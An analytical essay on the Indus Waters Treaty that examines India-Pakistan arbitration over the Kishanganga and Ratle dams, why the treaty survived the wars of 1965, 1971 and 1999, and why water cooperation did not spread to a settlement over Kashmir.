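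Pakistan first learned of the scheme in 1988, when India intended to build a reservoir of 220 million cubic metres. In 2006 India redesigned the project as a run-of-river plant with 18.35 million cubic metres of storage. Pakistan still objected, and in May 2010 it took two questions to a Court of Arbitration, the first set up under the treaty. It asked whether India could divert the river, and whether India could draw a reservoir down below the top of its dead storage outside an emergency.

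In September 2011 the court issued an interim order. India could continue with most of the project, including the diversion tunnel, but could not build permanent works on the riverbed that might prevent it from restoring the river's full flow. The two countries had to inspect the site together to check that India was complying.

In its main ruling, in February 2013, the court allowed the diversion on condition that India leave a minimum flow in the river. That December, the court set the minimum at 9 cubic metres a second. When less than that reaches the dam, India must let all of it through. Either country may ask for a review of the minimum once the diversion has run for seven years.

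The court ruled for Pakistan on drawdown. India may not lower a run-of-river reservoir below the top of its dead storage except in an unforeseen emergency, and the court held that a build-up of silt does not count as one. India asked the court to clarify that the answer would depend on conditions at each site, but the court replied in December 2013 that the prohibition was general. The court exempted plants already operating and those under construction whose designs Pakistan had not challenged. Baglihar therefore kept the permission Lafitte had given it, but any new plant on the same river would have to manage its silt some other way.

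India later completed the plant, but it is unclear whether India has kept to the minimum flow. Pakistan's commissioner told the later Court that he and his predecessor had been asking since 2014 to inspect the arrangements for releasing the water, without success. India was not there to answer him. His testimony is evidence that verification failed, but it does not establish that India withheld the flow.

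According to AquaPedia's *Baglihar Hydroelectric Plant*, an entry in an online collection of water disputes, Pakistan went to the court because it thought Lafitte had misread the treaty on the low outlets. If so, the court was the appropriate forum. Lafitte, an engineer, had considered how a good dam deals with silt, while the court, whose panel included lawyers, considered what the treaty was meant to prevent. They reached opposite conclusions on drawdown, which gave both governments a reason to care whether an engineer or a court heard the next case.

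### Ratle and the two tribunals

The next case covered the parts of Kishanganga's design that the court had not examined, and Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant on the Chenab that India had notified Pakistan about in August 2012. Pakistan objected to the freeboard, pondage, intakes, outlets and spillways. The commissioners discussed these objections in 2013 but made no progress. India later offered a concession on pondage, but this did not settle the dispute.

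On 19 August 2016 Pakistan requested a Court of Arbitration. India objected that requesting a court before going to the Commission or a Neutral Expert was against the letter and spirit of the treaty. Its commissioner began seeking an expert on 6 September, and on 4 October India asked the World Bank to appoint one. The Bank now had two requests about the same dams and called the situation "unprecedented". In December 2016 it paused both appointments to give the two countries time to agree on a procedure. They did not agree, and on 31 March 2022 the Bank lifted the pause and let both procedures go ahead, with Michel Lino as Neutral Expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the Court.

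Choosing between a neutral expert and a court of arbitration would have required the World Bank to interpret the treaty, which is not its job. The Bank avoided the choice by pausing both procedures for more than five years. It then let both go ahead, which it could have done at the start.

India took part in the expert's proceedings and boycotted the Court. It argued that the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same issues, that the expert was already dealing with both plants, and that nobody could compel it to join an illegal process. The argument has some merit as policy, because two bodies might give contradictory orders about a single dam, and a state that can go straight to a court has little reason to work through the treaty's earlier stages.

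In an award of 6 July 2023, the Court unanimously rejected all six objections it had drawn from India's letters. It held that Pakistan had raised a genuine dispute, that the Court was properly constituted despite India's absence, and that the appointment of an expert did not remove or limit its powers. The Court had the stronger argument on the order of events. The treaty bars arbitration only while an expert is dealing with the matter, and there was no expert in August 2016. If a later request for an expert could stop a court, any government could escape arbitration by making one.

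The Court's chairman had offered in February 2023 to coordinate with Lino. India opposed this, and Lino decided against it for the time being. On 7 January 2025 he ruled that he had the power to decide all the points India had put to him, because they were technical matters on the treaty's list. Each country had therefore won in the forum it preferred, India before Lino and Pakistan before the Court.

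In practice the two bodies divided the work. The Court interpreted the treaty in general terms and put off ruling on particular designs. Lino observed that the Court's questions were "at a higher level" than his and that answering them would not fully answer his. In its award of 8 August 2025, the Court then told each body to heed the other's binding decisions. It also read the design limits strictly, departing from Lafitte's reliance on modern engineering practice. Lino invited both countries to comment on the award. Only Pakistan did, and India went on calling the Court's decisions "null and void", as The Express Tribune's *Arbitration court upholds Pakistan's stance on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) reported. The two bodies have not so far issued the conflicting rulings that India warned about, but they could when Lino decides on the two plants.

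### The expert continues without India

India boycotted the Court but at first took part in Lino's proceedings. It filed its case with him in August 2023, and he toured both plants in June 2024. In letters of 26 May and 5 June 2025, India told him that it was holding the treaty in abeyance and asked him to suspend the hearings. He refused on 17 June. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), a press release from his registry, reports that he did so because a suspension would have lasted until India changed its mind, letting one party stop and restart the case at will. He took no position on the abeyance itself because both countries had told him it was outside his powers.

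India withdrew that summer from proceedings it had started. Lino went ahead with a meeting in Vienna in November 2025, where Pakistan presented its case over three days and then answered his questions. He sent India the transcript and invited comments, but received none. He also cancelled the second round of written arguments and any further site visits.

With only Pakistan taking part, the expert, Lino, needed another way to test what he was told. He chose computer modelling, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) explains. Four specialists from a French engineering firm are to simulate how sediment will move through the Chenab and settle in the Ratle reservoir, and how water will flow around the dam's intakes and spillways. They will also calculate how much silt collected behind the Kishanganga dam between 2019 and 2023. They run the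 models on Lino's instructions and give no opinion on whether a design complies with the treaty. Pakistan, which had until then only criticized India's plans, offered to draw up a complete alternative design for Ratle that the specialists could model. This is a serious effort at fairness, but India will not be there to point out bad assumptions.

Another problem is that India may build parts of the Ratle plant before Lino rules on them. Early in 2025 Pakistan asked him to seek a promise from India not to pour concrete for part of the spillway until after his next site visit. He replied in April that he had no power to do so. India's schedule had work on the spillway and intakes running from the end of 2025 to the second half of 2027, so he warned that India might have to alter finished concrete after his decision. In December he turned down Pakistan's request for a quick partial ruling on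 Ratle. He thought it unsound to judge outlets and intakes before settling the pondage they depend on, and he found press reports of faster construction vague and contradictory.

His final decision was then due around the end of January 2027. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that it is now due in July 2027, and that the Court has ordered India to keep parts of the Ratle dam below set levels until 90 days after the decision.

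### Did outside rulings weaken the Commission?

A report covered in Dawn called the Baglihar decision a sound basis for settling future water disputes. That looked right for a while, as the Commission went on to resolve the objections to three more Indian plants, Nimoo Bazgo, Chutak and Uri-II. Both commissioners could use the ruling, which dealt in cubic metres and gate levels, to predict what an outsider was likely to decide about the next dam. India told its parliament that the Baglihar decision was final and binding.

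NatStrat's *Revisiting the Indus Waters Treaty* argues the opposite, that Pakistan's objections reflect the anxieties of a downstream state more than any breach by India, and that Pakistan took Kishanganga to outsiders while the Commission was still discussing it. India made much the same complaint about Ratle in its August 2016 reply to Pakistan. If NatStrat and India are right, the prospect of an outside ruling gave Pakistan less reason to compromise with India's commissioner, and each new case gave India less reason to value the treaty.

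Pakistan does not seem to have rushed to seek outside rulings. It waited more than twelve years after its first objection to Baglihar before asking for an expert, and more than two decades after learning of the Kishanganga scheme before asking for a court. Its objections also did not stop India from building. By Pakistan's count, India has completed 52 plants on the Western Rivers since 1960, with a combined capacity of nearly 3,900 megawatts. India's frustration is still understandable. In 2007 Jammu and Kashmir had developed less than 2,000 of the 16,200 megawatts identified by surveys there, and Pakistan's objections were holding up both Tulbul and Kishanganga.

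The Commission has declined. Pakistan's commissioner testified that since 2018 it had met only once a year, for two days at most, and that it had made no inspections since 2019. The number of meetings proves little, because the Commission also met just once in many years of the 1970s and in most of the 1990s, before any outside case. The loss of inspections is more serious, because without them Pakistan cannot check for itself that India is carrying out a ruling. The commissioners had toured the rivers since 1961. But the tours stopped six years after the Kishanganga award, when the two governments were also at odds over many other issues, so the timing does not show that arbitration was the cause.

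Competition between the two kinds of judge did clearer damage. An engineer allowed India to flush silt from Baglihar, and Pakistan then took the issue to a court. When the court banned the practice for new plants, India insisted on an engineer. Each government kept to the letter of the decision it disliked but tried to change who would make the next one. The treaty had no agreed way to settle which kind of judge should decide, and successive cases took longer. Lafitte decided Baglihar 25 months after Pakistan's request, and the Kishanganga court needed 43 months. If Lino keeps to his timetable, his decision will come almost eleven years after India asked for it, with the Bank's pause accounting for about half of that time.

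India stayed away from the Court because it objected to parallel proceedings, but that objection doesn't explain why it also withdrew from the Neutral Expert's proceedings. The Neutral Expert, Lino, had accepted India's view of his powers in January 2025 and declined to interfere with construction at Ratle in April. India withdrew within months, telling him that it was holding the treaty in abeyance, a reason unrelated to how he had handled the case.

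## Why did the treaty keep working through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999?

Admirers of the treaty often cite the number of wars it has survived, which Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree* (2026) puts at three. The claim holds if "survived" means that neither government renounced the treaty and the two commissioners kept meeting, but it is weaker if it means that both governments did everything they had promised. In 1965 one of the two canal systems that India was meant to supply received no water, and in December 2001 India stopped Pakistani engineers from inspecting its works. The published record for 1971 and 1999 is limited.

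India's cooperation is harder to explain than Pakistan's, as an Oxford study, *The Great Indus Puzzle*, finds. India could in principle have used the rivers against its enemy, whereas Pakistan is downstream and has little water to withhold from anyone.

### 1965: water and money fall due

When war broke out in 1965, the treaty was halfway through its ten-year transition. India still owed Pakistan water from the Eastern Rivers at the Ferozepur headworks on the Sutlej and in a group of channels fed from the Ravi. The sixth of India's ten yearly payments towards Pakistan's replacement canals and dams was due on 1 November, less than six weeks after the ceasefire. The rains had been among the worst in India's history. Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of water supply to Pakistan under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965), a ministerial answer to India's upper house, acknowledges that Punjab's chief minister wanted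 the releases to Pakistan stopped.

India made the payment and kept releasing water at Ferozepur, but it sent nothing down the Ravi channels, which irrigated about 600,000 acres in Pakistan. Deliveries there were due from 21 September to 10 April, in amounts that Pakistan had to order in advance. K. L. Rao, the irrigation minister, told the Lok Sabha on 10 November 1965 that "fortunately" Pakistan had placed no order, so the Indian districts of Amritsar and Gurdaspur had kept the water. Zawahri (2014), in *Refugee rehabilitation and transboundary cooperation*, counts this as a failure to deliver, which India excused by citing the missing order. She relies on Indian parliamentary records, so her account lacks Pakistan's explanation. The delivery season had opened two days before the ceasefire, while the two armies faced each other across that part of Punjab.

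Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri said that India had made the payment in a non-convertible form, to be converted later, so for the time being it provided no sterling or dollars.

Many members of parliament thought that India should have paid nothing. They suspected that India's money had helped Pakistan build the concrete gun posts along the Ichhogil canal near Lahore. Rao replied that Pakistan had dug the canal with its own money before 1960, and that a gun post cost about 5,000 rupees. One member proposed withholding the instalment until Pakistan released Indian ships it was holding. The treaty's drafters had anticipated some of this pressure by requiring India to pay "without deduction or set off" for any financial claim on Pakistan arising outside the treaty. The house voted down two motions condemning the payment.

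Rao and Shastri explained the decision at length, and no comparable Indian account exists for the later wars. Much of Rao's case concerned water that India did not yet have. The Eastern Rivers carried an average of about 33 million acre-feet a year, of which India was using about 19 million (23 billion cubic metres), up from 8 million before partition. It was irrigating 7.8 million acres and expected to reach 12 million, including land in the Rajasthan desert. Rao argued that if India defaulted, Pakistan could go to a Neutral Expert or to arbitration, create confusion and demand its old supplies back. India had already paid 500 million of the 830 million rupees it owed, and defaulting would have wasted that money.

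Pakistan would have lost little if India had stopped paying. India's share was about 80 million rupees a year, while the World Bank was putting 600 to 700 million a year into the works. The Bank also lent to India and had helped arrange its other foreign aid.

Shastri said that the government had considered suspending payments and water but decided against it. He worried about world opinion on Kashmir, since Pakistan could argue that India's refusal of water proved that Pakistan needed the territory. He also expected an international tribunal to find India at fault, and thought the penalty might exceed the instalment. The speeches show that the government could defend compliance to its critics as being in India's interest, but not how much each reason mattered in cabinet, because both men were defending an unpopular decision and chose arguments that might persuade angry members.

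### 1971, 1999 and the standoff of 2001–02

By the war of December 1971, India owed Pakistan much less under the treaty. The last of its ten payments had fallen due in November 1969, and its duty to deliver water from the Eastern Rivers had ended on 31 March 1970. Only its lasting duties on the Western Rivers and in the Commission remained.

Zawahri writes that the Commission has met every May since 1960, including from December 1971 until 1976, when the two countries had no diplomatic relations. She does not describe what happened to the treaty during the 1971 war. The Salal dispute partly supports her claim, because it kept the commissioners in contact while the embassies were closed. It is not clear whether the monthly data arrived on time during and just after the fighting.

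The evidence for 1999 is no better. If Zawahri is right about the yearly meetings, the commissioners met in May, the month fighting began in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Saxena, a former Indian commissioner, writes that India did not commit "a single violation" in 1965, 1971, 1999 or at any other time. His article, on the website of India's High Commission in Guyana, argues India's case against the treaty. His claim is too sweeping, given the dry Ravi channels in 1965 and India's treatment of inspections in 2001.

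The standoff of 2001–02 never became a war, but it is better documented than the wars. Gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and both countries moved their armies to the border. On 24 December India suspended inspections by Pakistani engineers, according to *Troubled waters* (2002), a report in the Indian magazine Frontline. In February Pakistan accused India of virtually suspending the treaty.

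The Commission's yearly meeting, due in New Delhi by the end of May, then became a test of the treaty. In April, Pakistani officials said the treaty would be "automatically suspended" if India failed to invite them, according to Dawn's *Indus Treaty may be scrapped* (2002), although the treaty has no such rule. By 9 May, India had proposed dates. Dawn's *India threatens to scrap Indus treaty* reported that Bijoya Chakravarty, India's junior water minister, said two weeks later that the meeting might still be cancelled, and that if India scrapped the treaty Pakistanis "would have to beg for every drop of water".

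The meeting opened five days later, on 28 May, and the same minister now said India was committed to its treaties. The Indian government later told the Lok Sabha that the two sides had not discussed changing how they shared the water. Most of the argument was about Baglihar, whose site Pakistan had been asking to inspect for more than three years. India said the military build-up made a visit impossible. Pakistan gave India three months to agree and threatened to ask for a Neutral Expert.

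Zawahri treats this meeting as evidence that the Commission was insulated from politics. India received Pakistani officials in its capital while the two armies faced each other, despite domestic pressure to cancel the meeting. But it had also stopped the inspections, Pakistan's only independent check on what India was building.

### Did each country need the water too much to risk it?

Alam coined the term "water rationality" for the idea that states cooperate over shared rivers because good management and agreements can secure a long-term water supply and war cannot. On this view, even enemies will cooperate over water without first making peace. She was arguing against predictions of "water wars" and against the political scientist Miriam Lowi, who held that states must settle their wider conflict before they can openly cooperate on water. Alam cites the geographer Aaron Wolf, who found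 only seven minor armed clashes over water, and no war over it since two Sumerian cities fought about 4,500 years ago.

Her research on the Indus covers the negotiations of 1951 to 1960, so the later wars are a fair test of her idea. It implies that a state will keep a water agreement as long as its own future supply depends on that agreement. Pakistan always had that reason to keep the treaty, and India had it in 1965, when Rao made almost exactly her argument in a speech.

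After 1970 the idea explains India's behaviour less well. India is upstream on the Eastern Rivers too, and Pakistan had no physical way to take their water back, so India could have broken its promises on the Western Rivers without losing any of its own supply. Alam also accepts that governments sometimes follow "water irrational" policies, giving up long-term security for short-term gain. That is realistic, but it means her theory could explain a breach as easily as compliance.

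Alam (2002) is more convincing on a narrower claim in *Questioning the water wars rationale*, that leaders' public threats are poor evidence that a water war is coming. For example, Chakravarty made a threat that May, and the Commission held an ordinary meeting within a week.

### Did dividing the rivers leave less to quarrel over?

The case study *The Indus River Basin* (2007) describes the treaty as the only water agreement that physically divides a river system between states. In *Indus Waters Treaty in the public discourse*, Nagabhatla and Manhas (2026) attribute the treaty's survival through wars to the way it allocates the rivers. If they are right, trouble should have appeared where the two countries still had to handle water together and faded elsewhere.

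The 1965 lapse was on the Ravi channels, where India could deliver only the water Pakistan ordered. Those deliveries ended in 1970, so the two countries had no need to argue about them in 1971. The 2002 dispute was over a dam on the Chenab, one of the rivers where India builds and Pakistan has a right to object.

The division also took away the leverage that East Punjab had used against Pakistan in April 1948. Once Pakistan's link canals carried water from the western rivers to fields that the eastern rivers had irrigated, India could lawfully close the Ferozepur gates without drying out those fields. But Penn State researchers, who note that people often call the treaty a "divorce settlement", point out that it gives the two countries few ways to manage floods, damage to ecosystems or a changing climate together.

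But India remained upstream on the Western Rivers, even though the treaty assigned them to Pakistan. Dividing the rivers left India less to dispute there but gave it no reason to let the water through.

### Did inspections and data keep suspicion down?

Zawahri starts from a theory of international institutions which holds that enemies will not keep an agreement for long unless each can check that the other is not cheating. The Commission's tours and site visits let India and Pakistan check this. In her earlier article, *India, Pakistan and cooperation along the Indus River system* (2009), she argues that this monitoring eased each state's fear that the other was cheating and let both confirm the data they exchanged.

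The Commission's minutes from the 1960s show that it made many inspections and dealt with small practical matters, including timber that floated across the border on the Ravi and Chenab, and drains. It did this without calling on the World Bank. Zawahri contrasts the Commission with the joint water committee of Israel and Jordan. Their 1994 treaty gave that committee weaker procedures for settling disputes, so minor quarrels could require emergency meetings of national leaders. The contrast suggests that the Commission's stronger procedures may have helped, although the two pairs of countries differ in many other ways.

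Her theory implies that suspicion will rise and cooperation will suffer when inspections stop. Suspicion rose after December 2001, and Pakistan later took Baglihar to a Neutral Expert. Yet the treaty stayed in force while inspections were suspended, so the inspections cannot have kept India in it during that crisis.

Inspections mainly reassured Pakistan about India, but India was the country with a tempting way to break the treaty, so it must have had other reasons for holding back. This fits Zawahri's conclusion that both countries kept the treaty because it served their interests. However, she overstates the success of the Commission and the two foreign secretaries when she says they managed every issue but one, because they never settled the dispute over Tulbul.

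### Did the World Bank's money buy compliance?

Foreign money helped pay for the treaty, and both India and Pakistan stood to lose some of it. Alam lists loans to India of $33 million from the United States and $23 million from the Bank, which together matched the whole foreign-currency cost of a planned dam and power plant on the Beas. India was building that dam, at Pong, in 1965, so a quarrel with the Bank could have hurt Indian farmers.

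This explanation fits 1965 very well, and both Rao and Shastri used it. Zawahri's *Third party mediation of international river disputes* (2009) argues more generally that a mediator who coordinates donors in a treaty's first years can reduce disputes, and that a well-designed commission can then carry on without the mediator.

The World Bank's money cannot explain the treaty's survival in 1971, 1999 or 2002 in the same way. The Bank's financial role under the treaty was largely over by 1970, and Zawahri says that its remaining role in appointments was not enough to change how either state behaved. India kept borrowing from the Bank for other purposes, which may have encouraged caution, but there is no sign that the Bank used those loans to hold India to the treaty in the later crises.

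### Could India have cut off the water?

In May 2002 Uday Bhaskar, a naval officer at an Indian defence institute, answered Chakravarty's threat in the same Dawn report. "It is not as if we can turn off the tap in an hour," he said, explaining that India would first need large reservoirs. Frontline also reported that India had no storage on the Western Rivers and would need years to build any.

Pakistan also has some protection against changes in river flow. Dawn's *Pakistan thwarted India's military aggression* (2025) notes that the Tarbela and Mangla reservoirs can absorb these changes in the Indus and Jhelum with little effect on irrigation, but the Chenab has no such reservoir.

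A lack of dams could explain why India left the Western Rivers alone in 1971, 1999 and 2002, regardless of what its leaders wanted. It does not explain India's restraint in 1965, when the old headworks still gave it a quick way to cut supplies. Pakistan was less exposed by then, because the Ichhogil canal could bring Chenab water to some of the same land. Still, India's own farmers needed water, and India could have kept it at Ferozepur by closing the gates. Its choice to keep them open is the clearest case of restraint in the treaty's wartime record.

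### Did India fear for its reputation, or fear China?

Shastri's worry about Kashmir concerned reputation, and Rao said outright that India had a standing in the world to protect. The same concern appeared in 2002, when Ramaswamy Iyer, a former senior official and water expert, told the news agency IPS that India should not abrogate a treaty that all sides had negotiated for years and accepted, though he wanted to renegotiate it.

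Reputation may also help explain which duties India neglected. It could excuse its lapse in 1965 by saying that Pakistan had not ordered the water, and in 2002 by saying that the border was too dangerous for visitors. It still made the payment, released water at Ferozepur and took part in the yearly meeting. Failing to do any of these would have been obvious and hard to excuse. This explanation is plausible, but two episodes are not much evidence for it.

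India may have hesitated to cut off a downstream neighbour because China, which lies upstream of India on the Indus and the Sutlej, could follow the precedent. That risk would grow as China built more dams. But Rao and Shastri did not mention China among the reasons they gave in 1965, only three years after India had lost a war to it. Without records of what Indian cabinets discussed in 1971, 1999 or 2002, this explanation remains a conjecture.

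### Why the record cannot settle the matter

Several of the possible causes were present together in 1965 and had gone by 1971.

| | 1965 | 1971 | 1999 | 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India could quickly cut water that Pakistan's canals relied on | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bank and donor money for the treaty works was still at stake | Yes | No | No | No |
| India was waiting for Pakistan to give up eastern water | Yes | No | No | No |
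| India had to deliver water to Pakistan's canals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Documented lapse by India | No water in the Ravi channels | None found, but thin record | None found, but thin record | Inspections suspended |

The first four rows are identical. In no war did India have the money without the prospect of new water, or the reverse, so the record doesn't show which mattered more. The outcome also hardly varies, since the treaty stayed in force each time. Any cause that was present throughout, such as concern for reputation, therefore fits the whole record. Treaties on other rivers might help to separate the causes, but those treaties differ in other ways too.

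A less flattering explanation also fits the record. Up to 2002, India may never have had both the means and the motive to break the treaty in a way that would hurt Pakistan. In 1965 it had the means, but it stood to lose water, money and diplomatic support. By 2002 the motive was stronger. Jasjit Singh, a former head of the institute where Bhaskar worked, told IPS that it was incongruous for the water to flow "uninterrupted" to Pakistan while militants from there killed Indians. But by then India had no quick way to stop the flow.

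The treaty still mattered because it helped keep India from having both the means and the motive to cut off Pakistan's water at the same time. In 1965, India had reasons to comply because it stood to gain the Eastern Rivers and the World Bank was involved. Once the replacement canals were built, India could no longer use the old headworks as a weapon, and the treaty limited its ability to build dams that could serve the same purpose. But India's weakness was partly its own doing, since it had not built even the storage that the treaty allowed.

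The Baglihar dam, which divided the commissioners in May 2002, could have begun to change this. Pakistan said that the dam's gated spillways would let India raise the reservoir's capacity to 164,000 acre-feet (about 202 million cubic metres). The dam would stand on the Chenab, where Pakistan had no large reservoir to make up for a sudden loss of water.

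## Why did cooperation on water not lead to a wider peace?

India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir within five years of signing the Indus Waters Treaty. Lilienthal had hoped that shared work on the rivers would make Kashmir easier to settle. The theory behind his hope gives fairly specific reasons why cooperation on one subject should spread to others, but most of those reasons depend on conditions the treaty did not create.

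### How cooperation is supposed to spread

The best-known statement of functionalism is *A Working Peace System* (1943) by David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist working in Britain. Mitrany doubted that states would ever merge into a federation, but thought they might let international agencies run practical services such as railways and shipping. He expected borders to matter less to people as they came to depend on those services. The American political scientist Ernst Haas revised the theory after studying the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952.

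Between them, Mitrany and Haas offered three routes by which cooperation could spread:

- One task creates the need for another. Countries that open their steel markets to each other soon find that unequal rail charges distort the trade, so they have to agree on transport too.
- Officials who solve practical problems together come to trust each other, and they bring that trust to other subjects.
- Groups that profit from cooperation, such as firms, unions and farmers, organize across the border and press their governments for more of it.

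Mitrany wanted to keep practical work separate from political quarrels, as Eugene Black did at the World Bank. But Haas thought nobody could keep the two apart for long, and that cooperation spread when it affected interests people would fight for.

### Few tasks in common

The treaty's main provision for joint development is Article VII, "Future Co-operation". In it, India and Pakistan recognize "a common interest in the optimum development of the Rivers" and declare that they intend to cooperate "by mutual agreement" (text reproduced in University of Oregon's *The Indus Waters Treaty*). Either country may ask the other to install river gauges and weather stations or to dig drains. The other has to do so only as far as it considers practicable, and the country that asks must pay. They may also build engineering works together if both agree. The article sets no deadline and provides no budget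 or agency. India and Pakistan have made little use of it and have never built a dam or canal together.

India helped to pay for the replacement canals and dams in Pakistan, which could have made them a shared project. But Article V gives India no right to take part in decisions about them. India paid through the World Bank, and its engineers had no role in the largest construction programme the treaty produced.

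The two countries still had a few joint tasks. Pakistan has to maintain four drains that carry water across the border, and must deepen them if India asks and pays. Each country has to warn the other of unusual floods. In 1969 the Commission inspected defensive ditches that India had dug in Punjab and calmed Pakistani fears about them, according to Outlook India's *To Catch A Flow*. This is the closest case on record to cooperation on one task leading to cooperation on another, because a water commission was dealing with military construction, but nothing suggests that the two armies followed it with cooperation of their own.

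### Engineers without a political mandate

The Commission could not have widened its own work. Each commissioner's government sets his duties and pays his expenses. The Commission may study a new problem in developing the rivers only if both governments refer it, or if one refers it and the other gives its commissioner permission to proceed. Even two engineers who trusted each other completely would have needed their governments' consent to discuss anything new. The officials whom Haas studied had far more freedom, since the coal and steel authority could make binding decisions and raise its own money through a levy on producers.

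Rajeshwar Dayal, India's high commissioner in Pakistan, thought the water talks held a lesson for Kashmir. He told Nehru in 1960 that the canal negotiations had shown how "the very process of discussion could produce its own solution". Frontline's *Lessons of Murree* (2010) quotes his memoirs at length. Dayal wanted India to start talking about Kashmir without preconditions. He pointed to the settlement between Italy and Yugoslavia over Trieste, which had lasted although it sidestepped sovereignty.

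Functionalists would expect officials to learn in this way, but the learning depended on one man. Dayal left to run the United Nations mission in the Congo shortly before Nehru's visit to Pakistan. By his account, the deputy who replaced him shared a senior Delhi official's hostility to Pakistan. President Ayub Khan later reproached Dayal for leaving. Dayal may exaggerate his importance in his memoir, but the treaty provided no political office from which a successor could have continued his work.

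### Those who gained and those who lost

Farmers in both countries benefited from the treaty, but each group relied on its own government's waterworks, so neither had much reason to lobby for closer ties with the other country. The treaty also created no body where farmers from the two countries could meet.

The people who organized around the treaty were in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir, and they wanted to loosen it. The Chenab and Jhelum cross the territory before reaching Pakistan, so the limits on India's use of the Western Rivers fell heavily there. In April 1960, before the signing, an irrigation engineer in Jammu told an American diplomat that India had shelved a dam on the Chenab because Pakistan had informally objected (Haines, 2017, *Why Kashmir is at the heart of Indus Waters Treaty dispute*, an extract from his history of the rivers). The treaty allows some expansion of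 irrigation, although Haines writes that the state could only maintain what it had. The limits on storing water for electricity were a more serious constraint.

A Kashmiri politician quoted in Outlook India's *Fresh Demand For Compensation For Indus Water Treaty Losses* put the state's losses from the treaty at about 200 billion rupees between 1960 and 1998. He attributed the figure to a state cabinet committee, which was seeking compensation and so had an interest in a high number.

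Delhi did consult the state's government, but too late for it to have much chance of changing the terms. Gulhati, India's chief negotiator, recorded that he reviewed the treaty's provisions with the state's representatives in the first half of August, weeks before the signing. Frontline's *Kashmir & IWT* quotes the passage.

Sources disagree about how Jammu and Kashmir's legislature protested against the treaty. The Tribune's *Kashmir's rivers of disputes and sorrow* reports that the assembly voted in 2002 to terminate it, while Haines writes that the assembly demanded renegotiation in 2003. The official answer published by Rajya Sabha (2003) quotes a milder resolution, in which the state's upper house, the Legislative Council, asked Delhi on 3 March 2003 to review the treaty in the interest of Jammu and Kashmir. According to Down To Earth's *Indus water row resurfaces* (2003), the resolution's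 sponsors wanted compensation, and a state minister complained that the treaty had mainly helped other Indian states.

Nine days later the lower house considered a private member's resolution to scrap the treaty. The chief minister, Mufti Mohammed Sayeed, replied that India's international obligations made this impossible, but he agreed with "the spirit of the resolution" and promised to seek compensation, as Rediff's *Can't scrap Indus Water Treaty* (2003) reported.

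Much of this anger was directed at Delhi. Kashmir Times' *Forgotten Stakeholder* recounts that a Kashmiri delegation asked Prime Minister Manmohan Singh for compensation and for the transfer of hydropower projects to the state. Dialogue Earth's *Water issues spark furore in Jammu & Kashmir Assembly* reports that in 2011 the state's irrigation minister compared India's national hydropower company to the British East India Company. The protests show that the treaty gave people in the most contested part of the basin a grievance, with no organized group of beneficiaries to argue the other side. They do not show that Kashmiris opposed cooperation with Pakistan, because India could have met these demands without asking Pakistan for anything.

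### Talking about Kashmir anyway

During the negotiations, each government worried that a water treaty might weaken its claim to Kashmir. Haines found that India accepted Pakistani waterworks in Pakistani-administered Kashmir only if the wording protected India's claim to the whole territory. Pakistan asked the World Bank for similar protection.

Article XI confines the treaty to the use of the rivers' water and related matters. The treaty recognizes or waives no other claim unless it says so expressly, and each country promises not to cite it in support of its other claims or against the other country's. Article IV leaves existing territorial rights over the rivers, their beds and their banks unchanged.

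These clauses limited what the governments could argue from the treaty, but left them free to discuss Kashmir. Nehru and Ayub discussed it at the hill station of Murree on 21 September 1960, two days after the signing. The moment looked promising. The two countries had made progress on their borders in Punjab and Bengal, as The Book Review's *The curious history of India-Pakistan ties* notes. In Karachi the two leaders had also talked about travel, migrants' property, natural gas and scientific cooperation. Ayub's foreign minister had hinted that Pakistan would consider alternatives to a plebiscite in Kashmir.

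Frontline prints part of the note Nehru wrote about the Murree conversation that same day. Ayub urged a quick settlement that would satisfy India, Pakistan and the people of Kashmir. Nehru said the only practical course was to accept the position as it stood, with adjustments to the ceasefire line. Ayub answered that the line had no justification as a frontier and existed only because armies stood on either side of it. Nehru replied that any larger change would upset Kashmir and India's Muslims, and would require him to amend the constitution. He mentioned the uproar over Berubari, a small tract in Bengal that India had agreed to transfer to Pakistan.

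Ayub later complained that Nehru had stared out of the window and "shut up like a clam". Nehru's note suggests instead that he said a good deal but offered nothing new. It also records that he could not get Ayub to name a specific solution.

The next attempt came after China defeated India in a border war in late 1962. American officials had long wanted India and Pakistan to settle because, as the 2010 article *The United States and the Negotiation of the Indus Waters Treaty* explains, they meant the weapons they gave Pakistan for use against the Soviet Union. President Kennedy joined Britain in pressing for talks, against the advice of his ambassador in Delhi, John Kenneth Galbraith. The talks opened in Rawalpindi on 27 December, just after Pakistan had announced a border agreement with China covering part of Kashmir, according to Brookings' *Lessons from 1963 for India-Pakistan relations*.

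In the third of six rounds of talks, both sides drew lines on maps to divide Kashmir, according to the US State Department's *Notes on Discussion* from February 1963. The lines were far apart. Mohan, a political scientist at the University of Jammu, cites an Indian general's estimate that India would have given up at most about 3,500 square kilometres along the ceasefire line. Pakistan's ambassador in Washington described a plan that Pakistan had not yet shown to India. It would partition the outlying areas at once and transfer Ladakh and the Kashmir Valley to Pakistan about a year later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told him that the line Pakistan had actually proposed was "much more unrealistic" than India's.

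The United States and Britain then brought water back into the talks as part of a territorial bargain. Their draft outline would have given both countries access through the Valley and recognized Pakistan's interest in storing water on the Chenab. Rediff (2006), drawing on a book by the former American official Dennis Kux, reports that the draft reached Pakistan before India because of a bureaucratic mistake. Nehru used this as an excuse to end the initiative. Galbraith cabled that Nehru was "unquestionably angry", mainly because the Americans had turned his vague talk of a settlement into concessions he did not want to make.

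The talks ended without result in May 1963. Mohan argues that they did harm, because outsiders had imposed them and the two governments were negotiating in haste. Armed clashes followed, and the two countries went to war in 1965.

### Did keeping politics out also keep peace out?

The separation from politics that protected the treaty partly explains why cooperation did not spread. But the treaty separated water from politics in two ways, and they had different effects.

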